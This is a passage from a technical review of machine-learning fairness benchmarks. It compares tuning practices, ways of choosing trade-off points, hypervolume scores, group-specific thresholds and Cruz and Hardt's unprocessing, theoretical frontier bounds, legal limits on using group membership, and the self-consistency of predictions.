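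Han and colleagues also recorded accuracy and fairness throughout training. On tabular and image data, the fairness measures varied much more between runs than accuracy did, and LAFTR's were the steadiest. When training stops therefore affects the fairness result more than accuracy. They stop when the learning rate (the size of each training update) falls below 0.00001, and they report that this gives stable results. Their descriptions of the schedule conflict. The main text and one appendix describe cutting the learning rate to a tenth every 50 steps, which takes 150 steps from the stated starting value of 0.01. Another appendix describes starting at 0.001 and halving the rate every 50 steps, which would take 350.

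### Does the plain model have a gap to close?

A benchmark can only show whether a fairness method works if the unconstrained model has a gap that persists across runs. Han and colleagues checked for such a gap by training the unconstrained model ten times on each dataset, with a new split and random seed each time. The table gives some of the results as averages with standard deviations, in percentage points.

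| Dataset and groups | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 ± 3.1 | Yes |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 29.0 ± 6.7 | Yes |
| ACSIncome, sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 3.4 ± 0.6 | Yes |
| Bank Marketing, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 10.7 ± 5.7 | No |
| German Credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 14.5 ± 11.6 | No |
| KDDCensus, sex | 3.6 ± 1.6 | 15.0 ± 7.1 | No |
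| ACSEmployment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 10.8 ± 0.2 | No |
| ACSMobility, sex | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | No |

ACSPublicCoverage failed as well, so six of the ten tabular datasets are unsuitable by this check. (The equalized odds figures seem to add the gaps in true and false positive rates instead of taking the larger one.)

The datasets failed for different reasons. ACSMobility's gap is too small to be worth closing, and because the pooled plots divide by it, a change of 0.2 points would look like a doubling of unfairness. Bank Marketing has a sizeable gap, but it varies a lot between splits because the smaller of the two age groups has only about 1,070 of the 41,188 people. That is a reason to use more runs or report wider margins, but it doesn't make the gap any less real for the people in that group.

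Han and colleagues give no numerical cut-off, and they don't seem to have applied a consistent one. They rejected Bank Marketing but kept the dataset of online comments, whose gap by gender is 8.2 ± 3.4. In both datasets the gap is about two and a half times its standard deviation.

On ACSEmployment, the model's apparent fairness depends heavily on the measure used. The model predicts employment about equally often for men and women, and their true positive rates differ by only 0.9 points, so nearly all of the 10.8-point equalized odds gap comes from false positives. Prediction rates can match while false positive rates differ if the groups have different base rates. Suppose that 50% of one group and 42% of the other have a job, and that the model correctly identifies 90% of the employed people in each. If its false positive rates are 14% and 24.5%, it predicts employment for 52% of both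 groups. The benchmark's table marks ACSEmployment as unsuitable, but the dataset would give a researcher testing a method for equalized odds a large and very stable gap to reduce.

How the data are coded also affects the measured gaps. Han and colleagues reduce race to two groups, and on the census tasks the larger group is 1.3 to 1.6 times the size of the smaller one. White people outnumber Black people by far more than that, so the smaller group evidently merges several races. Merging can hide a gap. If a model approved 40% of White people, 45% of Asian people and 25% of Black people, and the last two groups were the same size, the gap between White and non-White people would be 5 points, but the gap between White and Black people would be 15. On ACSIncome, Han and colleagues found a gap of 9.8 points by race, while Ding and colleagues found 17.7 between White and Black people. The samples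 also differ, so the coding explains at most part of the difference between these results.

KDDCensus, another census dataset about incomes over $50,000, seems to reverse the labels used in Adult. Its positive class is almost 15 times as common as its negative class, so it must be low income, whereas Adult's is high income. The benchmark's equal opportunity gap for sex (0.8 points) therefore compares men and women with low incomes. Among people with high incomes, the gap is about 14 points, though it varies a lot between runs.

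### Tuning budgets and validation data

Han and colleagues spent nearly all their computing time tuning each method's trade-off parameter rather than its ordinary training settings. Every method used the same optimiser (the algorithm that updates the network's weights) and the same learning rate schedule, whether or not these suited it. Tan and colleagues criticise the benchmark for this and add that most of its methods date from before 2021.

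A fair tuning budget gives every method, including the unconstrained model, a comparable chance to find good settings. Giving each the same number of trials is not quite enough, because 25 trials cover one hyperparameter well but five badly. The researcher also needs to choose the settings on separate data, usually a validation split, and then score them once on the test split. Choosing on the test split would make the best of 25 equally good combinations of settings look about 2 standard deviations better than it should, and the best of 5 about 1.2, if the errors are unrelated. Han and colleagues split their data only into training and test parts. This does little harm as long as they plot every run, but a frontier picked from such a plot partly reflects luck.

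Tan and colleagues searched over optimisers, learning rates, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and each method's own settings, separately for every method and dataset. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and the work took over 10,000 hours on graphics processors. Optimiser and pretrained weights mattered consistently, while batch size, weight decay and network depth mattered less. The right optimiser varied by dataset, with SGD suiting CelebA and Adam suiting a dataset of skin conditions.

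The two benchmarks share one task, predicting wavy hair on CelebA with gender as the sensitive attribute. The unconstrained model had an accuracy of 82.5% in the Fair Fairness Benchmark and 86.6% in the newer benchmark by Tan and colleagues, with a demographic parity gap of about 33 points in both. Tuning is not the only cause of the accuracy difference, because Tan and colleagues also used pretrained weights and larger images. But a fairness method that lowered the stronger model's accuracy by two points would still be about two points more accurate than the weaker model. A paper that compared the method with the weaker model could report that it improved both accuracy and fairness.

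Tan and colleagues looked for "fairness without harm", meaning a smaller accuracy gap between groups with neither group worse off than under the tuned plain model. If no setting of a method achieved this on the validation split, they accepted one that helped the weaker group at the stronger group's expense or, failing that, one that harmed both. Only 49 of about 90 combinations of method and dataset landed in the same category on the validation and test splits, including two of seven for gap regularisation. Choosing settings on a validation split avoids the bias of choosing them on test data, but the choice can still be unreliable when the results are noisy.

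Gap regularisation reduced accuracy for both groups on five of the seven test sets but improved demographic parity on six. These results are compatible because the method aims to equalise approval rates, while Tan and colleagues selected its settings by accuracy within groups. Their conclusion that most fairness methods fail to beat a tuned plain model holds for users who want no group to lose accuracy, but is weaker for users who would accept some loss of accuracy to improve parity.

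The same caution applies to their favourite method, RandAugment, which distorts the training photographs at random and wasn't designed for fairness. It beat the plain model on all seven datasets, measured by accuracy or, on the two medical ones, by how well it ranked cases. But the gap between groups widened on five of the seven, mostly by less than one point. RandAugment is a good way to improve a classifier for everybody, but these figures don't support the claim that it consistently narrows gaps.

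### A study where tuning changed little

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested fairness methods on differentially private synthetic data. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation releases. To make the synthetic data, a program measures statistics of the real data, adds noise to them and generates artificial records that fit the noisy statistics. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained models on these artificial records and tested them on real ones, using eight fairness methods, four datasets, three types of classifier and 20 random seeds.

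The post-processing methods did best. The two in-processing methods, both versions of the reductions approach, kept their accuracy but closed less of the gap. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suspected that default settings might be limiting their performance, so they tried 25 combinations of settings for each method, but the trade-offs changed only slightly.

This result is narrow because the settings they varied only control how long and how finely the algorithm searches. They held fixed the permitted size of the fairness violation, which moves the method along its trade-off curve. They also left the underlying boosted trees at their defaults and show results only for COMPAS. So the study is good evidence that these two algorithms had already converged, and it doesn't conflict with the finding by Tan and colleagues that optimisers and pretrained weights matter for neural networks. A different fairness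 limit might still have brought the in-processing methods closer to the post-processing ones.

### Choosing one point from each curve

When two curves cross, neither method is better overall, and researchers usually pick one point from each curve and compare those. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) tested how much the choice of points matters. (Xudong Han, the first author, is not the Han of the Fair Fairness Benchmark.) Models had to predict which of 28 professions a person had from a short biography, and the people were divided into four groups by gender and economic status. One of the four fairness methods tested, INLP, repeatedly removes from the text's numerical representation the directions that reveal the group. The other three (ADV, DADV and A-ADV) are variants of adversarial training.

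They chose a setting for each method on validation data, using seven different criteria, and scored the chosen models on test data by their distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness. Smaller is better. Five of the criteria are enough to show the problem:

| How the setting was chosen | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, if fairness improves by at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
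| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, if accuracy falls by at most 10 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |

Each of the four methods ranks first under at least one criterion, on the same data and trained models. An author could therefore promote any of them using a defensible criterion. Earlier papers had used most of these criteria, and some had picked a point by looking at the plot.

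The distance to the ideal point is an attractive criterion because a model that dominates another always has a smaller distance. Angelozzi and Arcolezi use a version with equal weights for accuracy and fairness to compare stages of intervention. When neither model dominates the other, which one is closer depends on where the ideal point lies. The loan example has an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.20, and method M has 0.83 and 0.10, so neither dominates the other.

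| Policy | Distance to accuracy 1, gap 0 | Distance to accuracy 0.85, gap 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Method M | 0.197 | 0.102 |
| Reject everybody | 0.250 | 0.100 |

If the target is perfect accuracy, rejecting every applicant scores the same as the original model. If the target is the best accuracy anyone has reached, which sounds more realistic, rejecting every applicant scores best of the three policies. The formula gives equal weight to a one-point change in accuracy and a one-point change in the gap, and few lenders or applicants would agree with that.

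A comparison at a fixed fairness level avoids this exchange rate. The researcher sets a limit, such as a gap of at most 0.10, picks each method's most accurate setting within the limit on validation data, and reports its test accuracy and test gap. A bank might want to know which method is most accurate within such a limit. But some methods may be unable to meet the limit, a setting that meets it on validation data may exceed it on test data, and the ranking can change at another limit. Once the models are trained, reporting results at three or four limits requires no more training.

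### Scoring the whole curve

Hypervolume scores a whole trade-off curve, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a point on it. The researcher fixes a reference point with poor accuracy and a large fairness gap, then measures the area of all results that are better than the reference point and no better than something the method achieved. Fairea's area measure instead scores one result against a random baseline.

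Suppose M can reach an accuracy of 0.85 with a gap of 0.16, or 0.83 with a gap of 0.10. An invented rival, N, can reach 0.85 with a gap of 0.18, or 0.78 with no gap. The reference point is an accuracy of 0.75, which the bank gets by rejecting everybody, and the original gap of 0.20.

- M's stricter setting covers (0.83 − 0.75) × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.0080, and its milder setting adds a strip of (0.85 − 0.83) × (0.20 − 0.16) = 0.0008. The total is 0.0088.
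- N's stricter setting covers (0.78 − 0.75) × 0.20 = 0.0060, and its milder setting adds (0.85 − 0.78) × (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.0014. The total is 0.0074.

M wins, but if the reference accuracy is 0.50 instead, N wins with 0.0574 to M's 0.0338. Lowering the reference accuracy makes each unit of fairness worth more, which favors N because it is perfectly fair. A hypervolume therefore can't be interpreted without its reference point, and a careful evaluation uses several reference points.

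Han, Baldwin and Cohn proposed a similar score, the area under the trade-off curve, and a partial version that counts only the region a user would accept, for example above a minimum accuracy. The partial version is more useful because it gives no credit for settings that nobody would deploy. DADV had the largest full area, at 44.5, followed by A-ADV at 44.0. The two curves cross, so this small lead on one dataset is no reason to prefer DADV at any particular level of fairness.

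Hypervolume also ignores results that are not on a method's frontier, so a method that produces one excellent model and nine bad ones can score as well as a method that produces ten excellent ones. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) therefore adds an "inverted" hypervolume, measured from the best corner of the plot. Bad results lie far from that corner and enlarge the area, so a smaller value is better.

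Sakata and Fukuchi compared four other methods with their own, which adjusts a model's internal features so that changing its thresholds later loses less accuracy. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, FairBiNN had a higher hypervolume than their method (0.89 against 0.86), but its inverted hypervolume was also much higher (0.26 against 0.10). On CelebA, EPO came second of the five methods by hypervolume and last by inverted hypervolume. A developer who can train many models and keep the best one could reasonably choose FairBiNN or EPO, while one who can train only a few has more reason to worry about the bad settings. The rankings mostly stayed the same when Sakata and Fukuchi changed the reference point, but they measured fairness only by demographic parity, so one can't tell from their scores how the same models would rank on equal opportunity.

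## Unprocessing: comparing every method with group-specific thresholds

Hypervolume ranks fairness methods against one another, but a developer also needs to know whether any of them beats group-specific thresholds applied to an ordinary model's scores. Hundreds of papers since 2016 have reported improvements on this form of post-processing. Cruz and Hardt suspected that many of these improvements came from how researchers had run the comparisons, and they identified two common errors.

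One error is to build the methods on different underlying models, so that a method may win only because its model predicts better. The other is to compare methods under different levels of constraint. Most pre-processing and in-processing methods shrink a gap between groups without closing it, while researchers usually apply post-processing to close it completely, which lowers accuracy more.

### Why equal error rates can require a lottery

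Suppose the bank's model gives every applicant a score. Each threshold produces a false positive rate and a true positive rate in group A. Plotting these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, gives A's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from (0, 0), where the bank rejects everybody, to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. The bank can also choose between two thresholds at random for each applicant, which gives a point on the straight line between their two points on the plot. It can therefore reach any point in the curve's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the curve.

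Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, so their common point must lie where the two hulls overlap. If A's curve runs below B's, the best common point is on A's hull and below B's. No single threshold puts B below its own curve, so the bank must randomize some of its decisions about B. According to *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), the result is no better than the model's performance on the group it serves worst, and often worse.

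The loan model illustrates the loss of accuracy. It produces only yes-or-no decisions, so each group has one useful point besides the two corners. Both points have a true positive rate of 0.60, but the false positive rate is 0.138 for A and 0.012 for B. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding the best common point is a small linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. Here the best common point is A's, so the bank leaves A's decisions unchanged. In B, it rejects about 9% of the 50 approved applicants at random and approves about 13% of the 450 rejected ones at random. B's false positive rate rises to 0.138 and its true positive rate stays at 0.60. The equalized odds gap is now zero, but accuracy has fallen from 0.85 to 0.796, and more than half of the loans in B go to applicants whom the model rejected and the bank then approved at random.

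Cruz and Hardt allow some slack, r. Each group gets its own point inside its own hull, and the program minimises the cost of errors

cost = (cost of a false positive) × p₀ × FPR + (cost of a false negative) × p₁ × (1 − TPR)

subject to |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ r and |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| ≤ r

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of people with the unfavourable and the favourable label, and FPR and TPR without a group are the rates for everybody. The cost and the limits are all linear, so this is still a linear program, and solving it usually takes a few seconds. Setting r to 0 gives the strict version. Popular software packages did not offer the relaxed version, so Cruz and Hardt released their own.

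With r = 0.05, the bank only has to raise B's false positive rate to 0.088, and accuracy is 0.820. Closing the last 0.05 of the gap therefore lowers accuracy by about 2.4 points. If a paper compared strict post-processing with a rival that left a gap of 0.05, the rival would gain those 2.4 points from the looser constraint. When the bank has full scores, a little slack can also make the lottery unnecessary. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, a slack of 0.05 put every group back on the edge of its own hull.

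Exact equality can also be impossible on a finite sample. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two people with the favourable label in one group and three in the other. The true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so a deterministic model can match the rates only by approving all five people or none.

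### Undoing a fairness method

The relaxed program deals with unequal constraints, and unprocessing deals with unequal underlying models. The researcher takes a trained fair model, keeps its scores, and chooses the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness (in the program above, r has no limit). The result is the most accurate classifier those scores allow, which the researcher can compare with any ordinary unconstrained model.

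Suppose the bank tries a new in-processing method, F, built on boosted trees. F's scores for the 1,000 applicants fall into three bands in each group, and F approves everyone with a score above 0.5.

| Group | F's score | Would repay | Would default | F's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 105 | 15 | Approve |
| A | 0.45 | 30 | 20 | Reject |
| A | 0.10 | 40 | 290 | Reject |
| B | 0.80 | 33 | 3 | Approve |
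| B | 0.55 | 12 | 18 | Approve |
| B | 0.10 | 30 | 404 | Reject |

F has a true positive rate of 0.60 in both groups and false positive rates of 0.046 and 0.049, so its equalized odds gap is about 0.003. Its accuracy is 0.864, compared with 0.796 for the old loan model with strict post-processing, so F seems to beat post-processing by almost seven percentage points.

To unprocess F, the bank changes its decisions for the middle score bands. In group A, 30 of the 50 people with a score of 0.45 would repay, so approving them adds ten correct decisions. In group B, only 12 of the 30 people with a score of 0.55 would repay, so rejecting them adds six. F's training had pushed A's scores down and B's up to bring the error rates together. Undoing that adjustment gives an accuracy of 0.880 and a gap of 0.33. The old loan model's unconstrained accuracy is 0.850, so F's scores are three points more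 accurate when neither model is constrained. If the bank wants a gap of 0.003, it can move the two thresholds back and get F's decisions again. F's seven-point lead came from its better scores and from the old model having only yes-or-no decisions to adjust.

Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model. If its scores are calibrated within groups, approving someone with a score of r has an expected cost of (1 − r) times the cost of a false positive, and rejecting them costs r times the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at

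threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The formula gives the same best threshold for every group. When false positives and false negatives count equally, that threshold is 0.5, which is roughly what ordinary training produces.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used four ordinary types of model (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) and five fairness methods. The two pre-processing methods are LFR and the correlation remover, which removes the features' linear correlation with the sensitive attribute. The three in-processing methods are exponentiated gradient and grid search, which are both versions of the reductions method, and FairGBM, which trains boosted trees under a fairness constraint. Not every method works with every model, so there are 20 combinations, including the four models without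 a fairness method.

For each dataset, they:

1. trained each pairing with 50 randomly drawn settings, which gives 1,000 models, on 60% of the data;
2. unprocessed all 1,000 models on a validation split of 20%;
3. picked the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness;
4. solved the relaxed program for that one model at every slack from zero up to its own gap, in steps of 0.01;
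5. scored the resulting thresholds and all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

They did this for the five folktables census tasks with four racial groups, for the same five tasks with only White and Black people, and for MEPS, a medical survey, where the model predicts whether a person used medical services at least ten times in a year. The 11 scenarios involved 11,000 models and about 20,500 hours of processor time in total.

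In all 11 scenarios, applying group-specific thresholds to the one chosen model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the fairness methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-off curves, while LFR reached small gaps between groups but lost a lot of accuracy. The two versions of the reductions method took between ten and a hundred times as long to train as plain boosted trees.

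On ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, the chosen model was ordinary boosted trees. On the other three census tasks, it was boosted trees trained with a fairness method, which was the correlation remover on ACSTravelTime and ACSEmployment and grid search on ACSMobility. (One appendix caption names grid search for ACSEmployment as well.) These three results fit the claim in the same way as F does. Models are chosen for their accuracy after unprocessing, which removes the fairness adjustment, so a fairness method can win at this stage only by producing more accurate scores.

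Luck may explain most of these wins. Only 50 of the 300 boosted-tree models on each task were plain. If all six kinds were equally accurate, a plain model would come top about one time in six, but one came top in two cases out of five. The fairness methods also used far more computing time, which Cruz and Hardt suggest is one reason some of them generalised slightly better.

They recommend taking the best unconstrained model available and optimising its thresholds. The experiment supports a slightly different rule, which is to start with the model that gives the most accurate scores, however it was trained. A developer who trains only unconstrained models could miss out on some accuracy on three of the five tasks, though probably not much.

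### How much the experiment tests

Part of the result is true by construction. A fair model that approves everybody above a common threshold is using one of the threshold rules that post-processing can choose from. The best pair of thresholds on its scores is therefore at least as accurate at the same gap between groups, on the data used to set the thresholds. The experiment is needed to test whether a single model, chosen for accuracy alone, is enough at every level of fairness. This could have turned out to be false, for instance if a slightly less accurate model had made errors that were easier to equalise across groups.

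Ten of the 11 scenarios come from the same survey. With two racial groups, the most accurate model on ACSMobility and ACSEmployment already had a gap below 0.01, so there was nothing for any method to correct. The four-group versions are much harder. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four groups and 0.16 with two.

MEPS is the only outside check, and it is small, with 23,380 people for training and 15,675 for testing. Its confidence intervals are wide, so "matched" there partly means that there was too little data to distinguish the methods. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores may be further from ideal on small datasets.

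They also tested only five of several hundred fairness methods, because few have usable public code. The five included no adversarial method and left out HSIC, the strongest method in the Fair Fairness Benchmark. They used only tabular data and measured fairness only by equalized odds. Someone who needs a small demographic parity gap would have to set the thresholds differently. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that if base rates differ, a classifier with no gap in either demographic parity or equalized odds is no more accurate than giving everybody the same answer. In the loan example, that accuracy is 0.75.

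### A theorem and its counterexamples

Much of this result was predictable from earlier theory. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is close to Bayes optimal, post-processing it is close to the best possible way of achieving equalized odds. The Bayes optimal score is each person's true probability of having the favourable label given their features and group.

Suppose a rule satisfies equalized odds, however complicated its use of the features, and approves 40% of the people in one group whose true probability of repaying is 0.7. A second rule could instead approve each of these people with a probability of 40%. Among people with the same true probability, the features carry no further information about who will repay, so both rules approve the same share of repayers and of defaulters. The group's error rates and accuracy stay the same, so the best rule needs only the score and the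 group. The argument also covers demographic parity, since a group's approval rate follows from its error rates and its base rate.

The theorem fails if the model discards information, and Woodworth and colleagues built examples of this. In one, half of the people have the favourable label. The group matches the label 90% of the time (most of group 1 has the favourable label and most of group 0 does not), and a single feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores the feature, approves all of group 1 and rejects all of group 0, with an accuracy of 0.90. Post-processing uses only that decision and the group, which are now identical, so it can equalise the error rates only by treating everybody alike, and accuracy falls to 0.50. But a classifier that used only the feature would satisfy equalized odds with an accuracy of 0.80.

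The failure disappears if post-processing starts from the probabilities.

| Group | Feature | True probability of the favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 approve exactly the people whose feature is 1, which brings accuracy back to 0.80.

Woodworth and colleagues' other example is harder to dismiss because its score is trained in the standard way. If the model may use only one input, the best choice is the group, so the score again depends only on the group and post-processing again does no better than chance. A lender whose scorecard is limited to a handful of inputs faces a milder version of this problem, particularly if one input is a close proxy for the group. Woodworth and colleagues concluded that, in general, fairness has to be imposed during training.

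That conclusion is mathematically correct, and Cruz and Hardt do not dispute it. They respond that the counterexamples did not appear among 11,000 models on real tabular data, probably because boosted trees produce scores close to the best possible. If so, the practical question for any new dataset is how close its scores can come to the best possible, which is most doubtful for small datasets, very simple models, and images or text.

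### Two replies from 2026

Chai and colleagues argue that frontiers built by post-processing are too low to serve as a benchmark. They study the best trade-off for a given architecture, such as one kind of image network, whereas Cruz and Hardt let the type of model vary. They prove that any result obtained by randomly flipping a model's yes-or-no decisions can be strictly improved by combining flipping with a change of thresholds. The proof lowers both groups' false positive rates by the same amount, with true positive rates fixed, until one group's point touches its ROC curve. This raises accuracy and leaves the gap between the groups unchanged.

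The proof is sound, but it does not apply to Cruz and Hardt, whom the paper does not cite. The improved region in the proof is the convex hull of the ROC curve, which the relaxed program already searches. The proof does apply to the lottery in the loan example, which was based only on yes-or-no decisions.

Their experiments come closer to a real challenge. They retrain only the last layer of a trained network, with a separate constant for each group. Changing only these constants is equivalent to setting group-specific thresholds, so the method includes such thresholds as a special case and is slightly more flexible. The table gives accuracy and equalized odds gap (the sum of the differences between groups in the two error rates) in percent, averaged over three runs.

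| Dataset | Plain network | Random flipping | Group-specific thresholds | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6 / 38.9 | 62.3 / 9.9 | 63.6 / 2.2 | 63.9 / 1.0 |
| Adult | 85.2 / 20.7 | 82.1 / 10.8 | 82.1 / 3.0 | 83.5 / 3.1 |
| CelebA | 82.7 / 26.4 | 79.6 / 11.8 | 80.8 / 5.5 | 81.5 / 3.0 |

Thresholds left a clearly smaller gap than random flipping. Retraining was 0.3 to 1.3 points more accurate than thresholds, but the standard deviations of the threshold results are 0.5 to 1.3 points, and three runs are too few to settle a difference of that size. Chai and colleagues describe splitting the data only into training and test sets. Flipping was meant to close the gap completely but left about ten points of it on the test data, which could happen if it was fitted to the same data as the network. Cruz and Hardt set their thresholds on separate validation data. On demographic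 parity, a different score-based post-processing method came within 0.4 points of the retrained layer's accuracy on all three datasets, with gaps of about the same size.

So the results are consistent with a small advantage for retraining when a network's scores are imperfect, as one would expect from the theorem. They do not show that retraining would beat group-specific thresholds on a better model.

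Wilms and Heitz, whose frontier does not depend on the kind of method, prove that the best trade-offs always come from group-specific thresholds on the true probability. If a rule does not use a threshold for some group, it must sometimes approve a person in that group with a low probability of repaying while rejecting someone with a higher one. Shifting approvals from the first to the second, in amounts that leave the group's average benefit unchanged, raises the lender's profit without affecting fairness. Repeating the shift eventually produces a threshold rule.

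The frontier therefore depends on the population only through the distribution of true probabilities in each group, so estimating it doesn't require a good classifier. Different methods that all aim at the frontier should also make much the same decisions.

The theorem does not cover equalized odds, the measure that Cruz and Hardt used. Each shift keeps one average per group fixed, whereas equalized odds fixes two, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. This is also why Wilms and Heitz need no randomization, while strict equalized odds often does. The theorem by Hardt and colleagues covers equalized odds.

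The frontier can also contain rules that nobody should adopt, so a method that falls short of it may be the better one. Wilms and Heitz consider a medical treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms those who do not, and measure fairness by each group's average benefit. In their synthetic population, most rules on the frontier treat the people most likely to have the disease in one group and those least likely to have it in the other, because harming people in the better-off group equalises the averages with little loss of performance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with equal precision, under which a profit-maximising lender may turn down the best applicants from the smaller group.

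### Estimating the best achievable frontier

Experiments with real methods give only a lower bound on the best achievable frontier. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) worked out an upper bound in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. They call the unfairness that even the best classifier cannot avoid "aleatoric" and the distance between an actual classifier and that limit "epistemic". If the best existing methods come close to the upper bound, new methods can improve little on them.

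With two groups and two labels, a classifier's accuracy and fairness gaps follow from the rates at which it approves people of each group and label. Finding the best classifier therefore reduces to the much smaller problem of finding the best set of rates. The difficulty is knowing which rates a real classifier could produce. Wang and colleagues use a result by the statistician David Blackwell, which can be read as a statement about betting. Someone who knows only the classifier's decision about a person cannot win more on average, on any set of bets about that person's group and label, than someone who knows all the person's features. Each set of bets gives one constraint on the rates.

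There are infinitely many such bets, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

1. Find the most accurate set of rates that meets the fairness limit and the constraints so far.
2. Look for the bet that these rates violate most.
3. Add it as a constraint and repeat, until the algorithm finds no violation or has run for a fixed number of rounds.

Stopping early leaves out some constraints, so any error makes the estimated best accuracy too high. Without the betting constraints, the estimate was close to 100% at every level of fairness, which made it useless as a reference point.

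The frontier that Chai and colleagues propose has this weakness. Their upper bound requires only that no fair classifier be more accurate than the plain model overall, or than the best ordinary model within each group. For the loan model, these limits would allow a bank to reach an accuracy of 0.836 with no equalized odds gap by never lending to a defaulter and approving 34% of the people who would repay, whether or not the applicants' features make that possible. Because the bound is loose, their nearly flat frontier on real data doesn't support their conclusion that equalized odds need not reduce accuracy. They themselves estimate that closing the gap completely with thresholds lowers accuracy by 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4 on Adult.

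Wang and colleagues compared four post-processing methods and the reductions method with their bound. On Adult and COMPAS, the reductions method and a post-processing method called FairProjection came close to the bound when they started from a near-optimal model. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarking new methods on these datasets has diminishing returns. This agrees with Cruz and Hardt but rests on a quite different kind of evidence.

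Estimating the frontier requires a trained model of how likely each combination of group and label is, given the features, and Chai and colleagues object that errors in that model carry over into the frontier. Wang and colleagues avoided sampling error by training on the whole dataset and drawing the test set from it. Their result therefore treats the people in the dataset as the entire population and doesn't show how well a method would generalise to new people.

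They also used the bound to study missing data. They deleted 10% of the entries for men in Adult and for white defendants in COMPAS, and 10%, 50% or 70% of the entries for women and for Black defendants, then filled in each missing entry with the most common value. As more entries went missing for one group, both the bound and the performance of the reductions method fell. No fairness method can recover the lost information, so collecting better data on the group would help more than a better algorithm.

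### Needing to know each person's group

Group-specific thresholds have a drawback that accuracy and fairness scores do not measure. The decision-maker must know each person's group when making the decision, and must treat people with identical scores differently depending on their group. In US law this looks like disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. European law has a similar concept, direct discrimination. Wilms and Heitz note that using the protected attribute may be illegal in practice. A method that never uses it solves a harder problem, so losing to group-specific thresholds does not make that method a worse choice for a lender who may not use them.

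The law also gives a reason to estimate the frontier, since a court in a discrimination case may ask whether the decision-maker could have reached its goal with less inequality. But a frontier built from group-specific thresholds could hold a lender to a standard that it can meet only by breaking another rule. The method of Wang and colleagues is more useful here because the features need not include the group. Running it with and without the group would show how much a ban on using the group would reduce accuracy.

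A classifier without access to the sensitive attribute can still treat groups differently. Wilms and Heitz ran one such in-processing method, PF-SMG, on Adult and compared its decisions with those of a logistic regression, also trained without the attribute, to which they applied group-specific thresholds. At a demographic parity gap of 0.05, PF-SMG was in effect using a lower threshold for one group than for the other, because it had learned to use other features that are correlated with the group.

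Their frontier was clearly better than PF-SMG's, even at the point of highest accuracy, where both groups share one threshold and knowing the group doesn't help. They attributed the gap to PF-SMG's blurred cut-offs. Some of the blur is probably an artefact of plotting PF-SMG's decisions against the logistic regression's scores, because a sharp cut-off on one model's scores looks blurred on another's. They picked their best thresholds on the test set, but with 40,222 people in it, this can have inflated the result only slightly.

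Wilms and Heitz ask whether, if group-specific thresholds count as discrimination, a model that reproduces them without seeing the group should count as well. The indirect version is arguably worse for some people. A woman whose job and working hours resemble those of most men in the data would get the men's cut-off, whereas explicit thresholds would give her the women's.

*CAFP* (2026) proposes a post-processing method that needs no group labels at prediction time. It queries the model twice for each person and averages the answers, following the idea of counterfactual fairness, that a decision should not change if the person had belonged to another group. Averaging can cancel the direct influence of group membership on the score, but it has no obvious way to remove the influence of features correlated with group membership, so a sizeable gap could remain.

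Even where using group membership is legal, a group may have too few records for it to help. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six corrections applied to the output of a vendor's early warning system for students. Only 42 students had an unknown gender, and a method that fits a separate model to each group's scores brought no improvement for them because there were too few to learn from. Two of the six corrections also treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, which for one attribute meant adjusting decisions in favour of students who were already advantaged.

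## Random variation and researchers' choices: how far results move

Group-specific thresholds, like every fairness method, depend on the particular people in the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often training on a different draw of people changes the decision about a given person. They split a dataset into training and test parts and drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training part, each made by picking people at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample was as large as the training part. They trained one model on each sample, ran all 101 on the same test people, and repeated this on five or ten splits.

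### Self-consistency

Self-consistency is the probability that two models trained in this way agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models give one answer and B₁ give the other, the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

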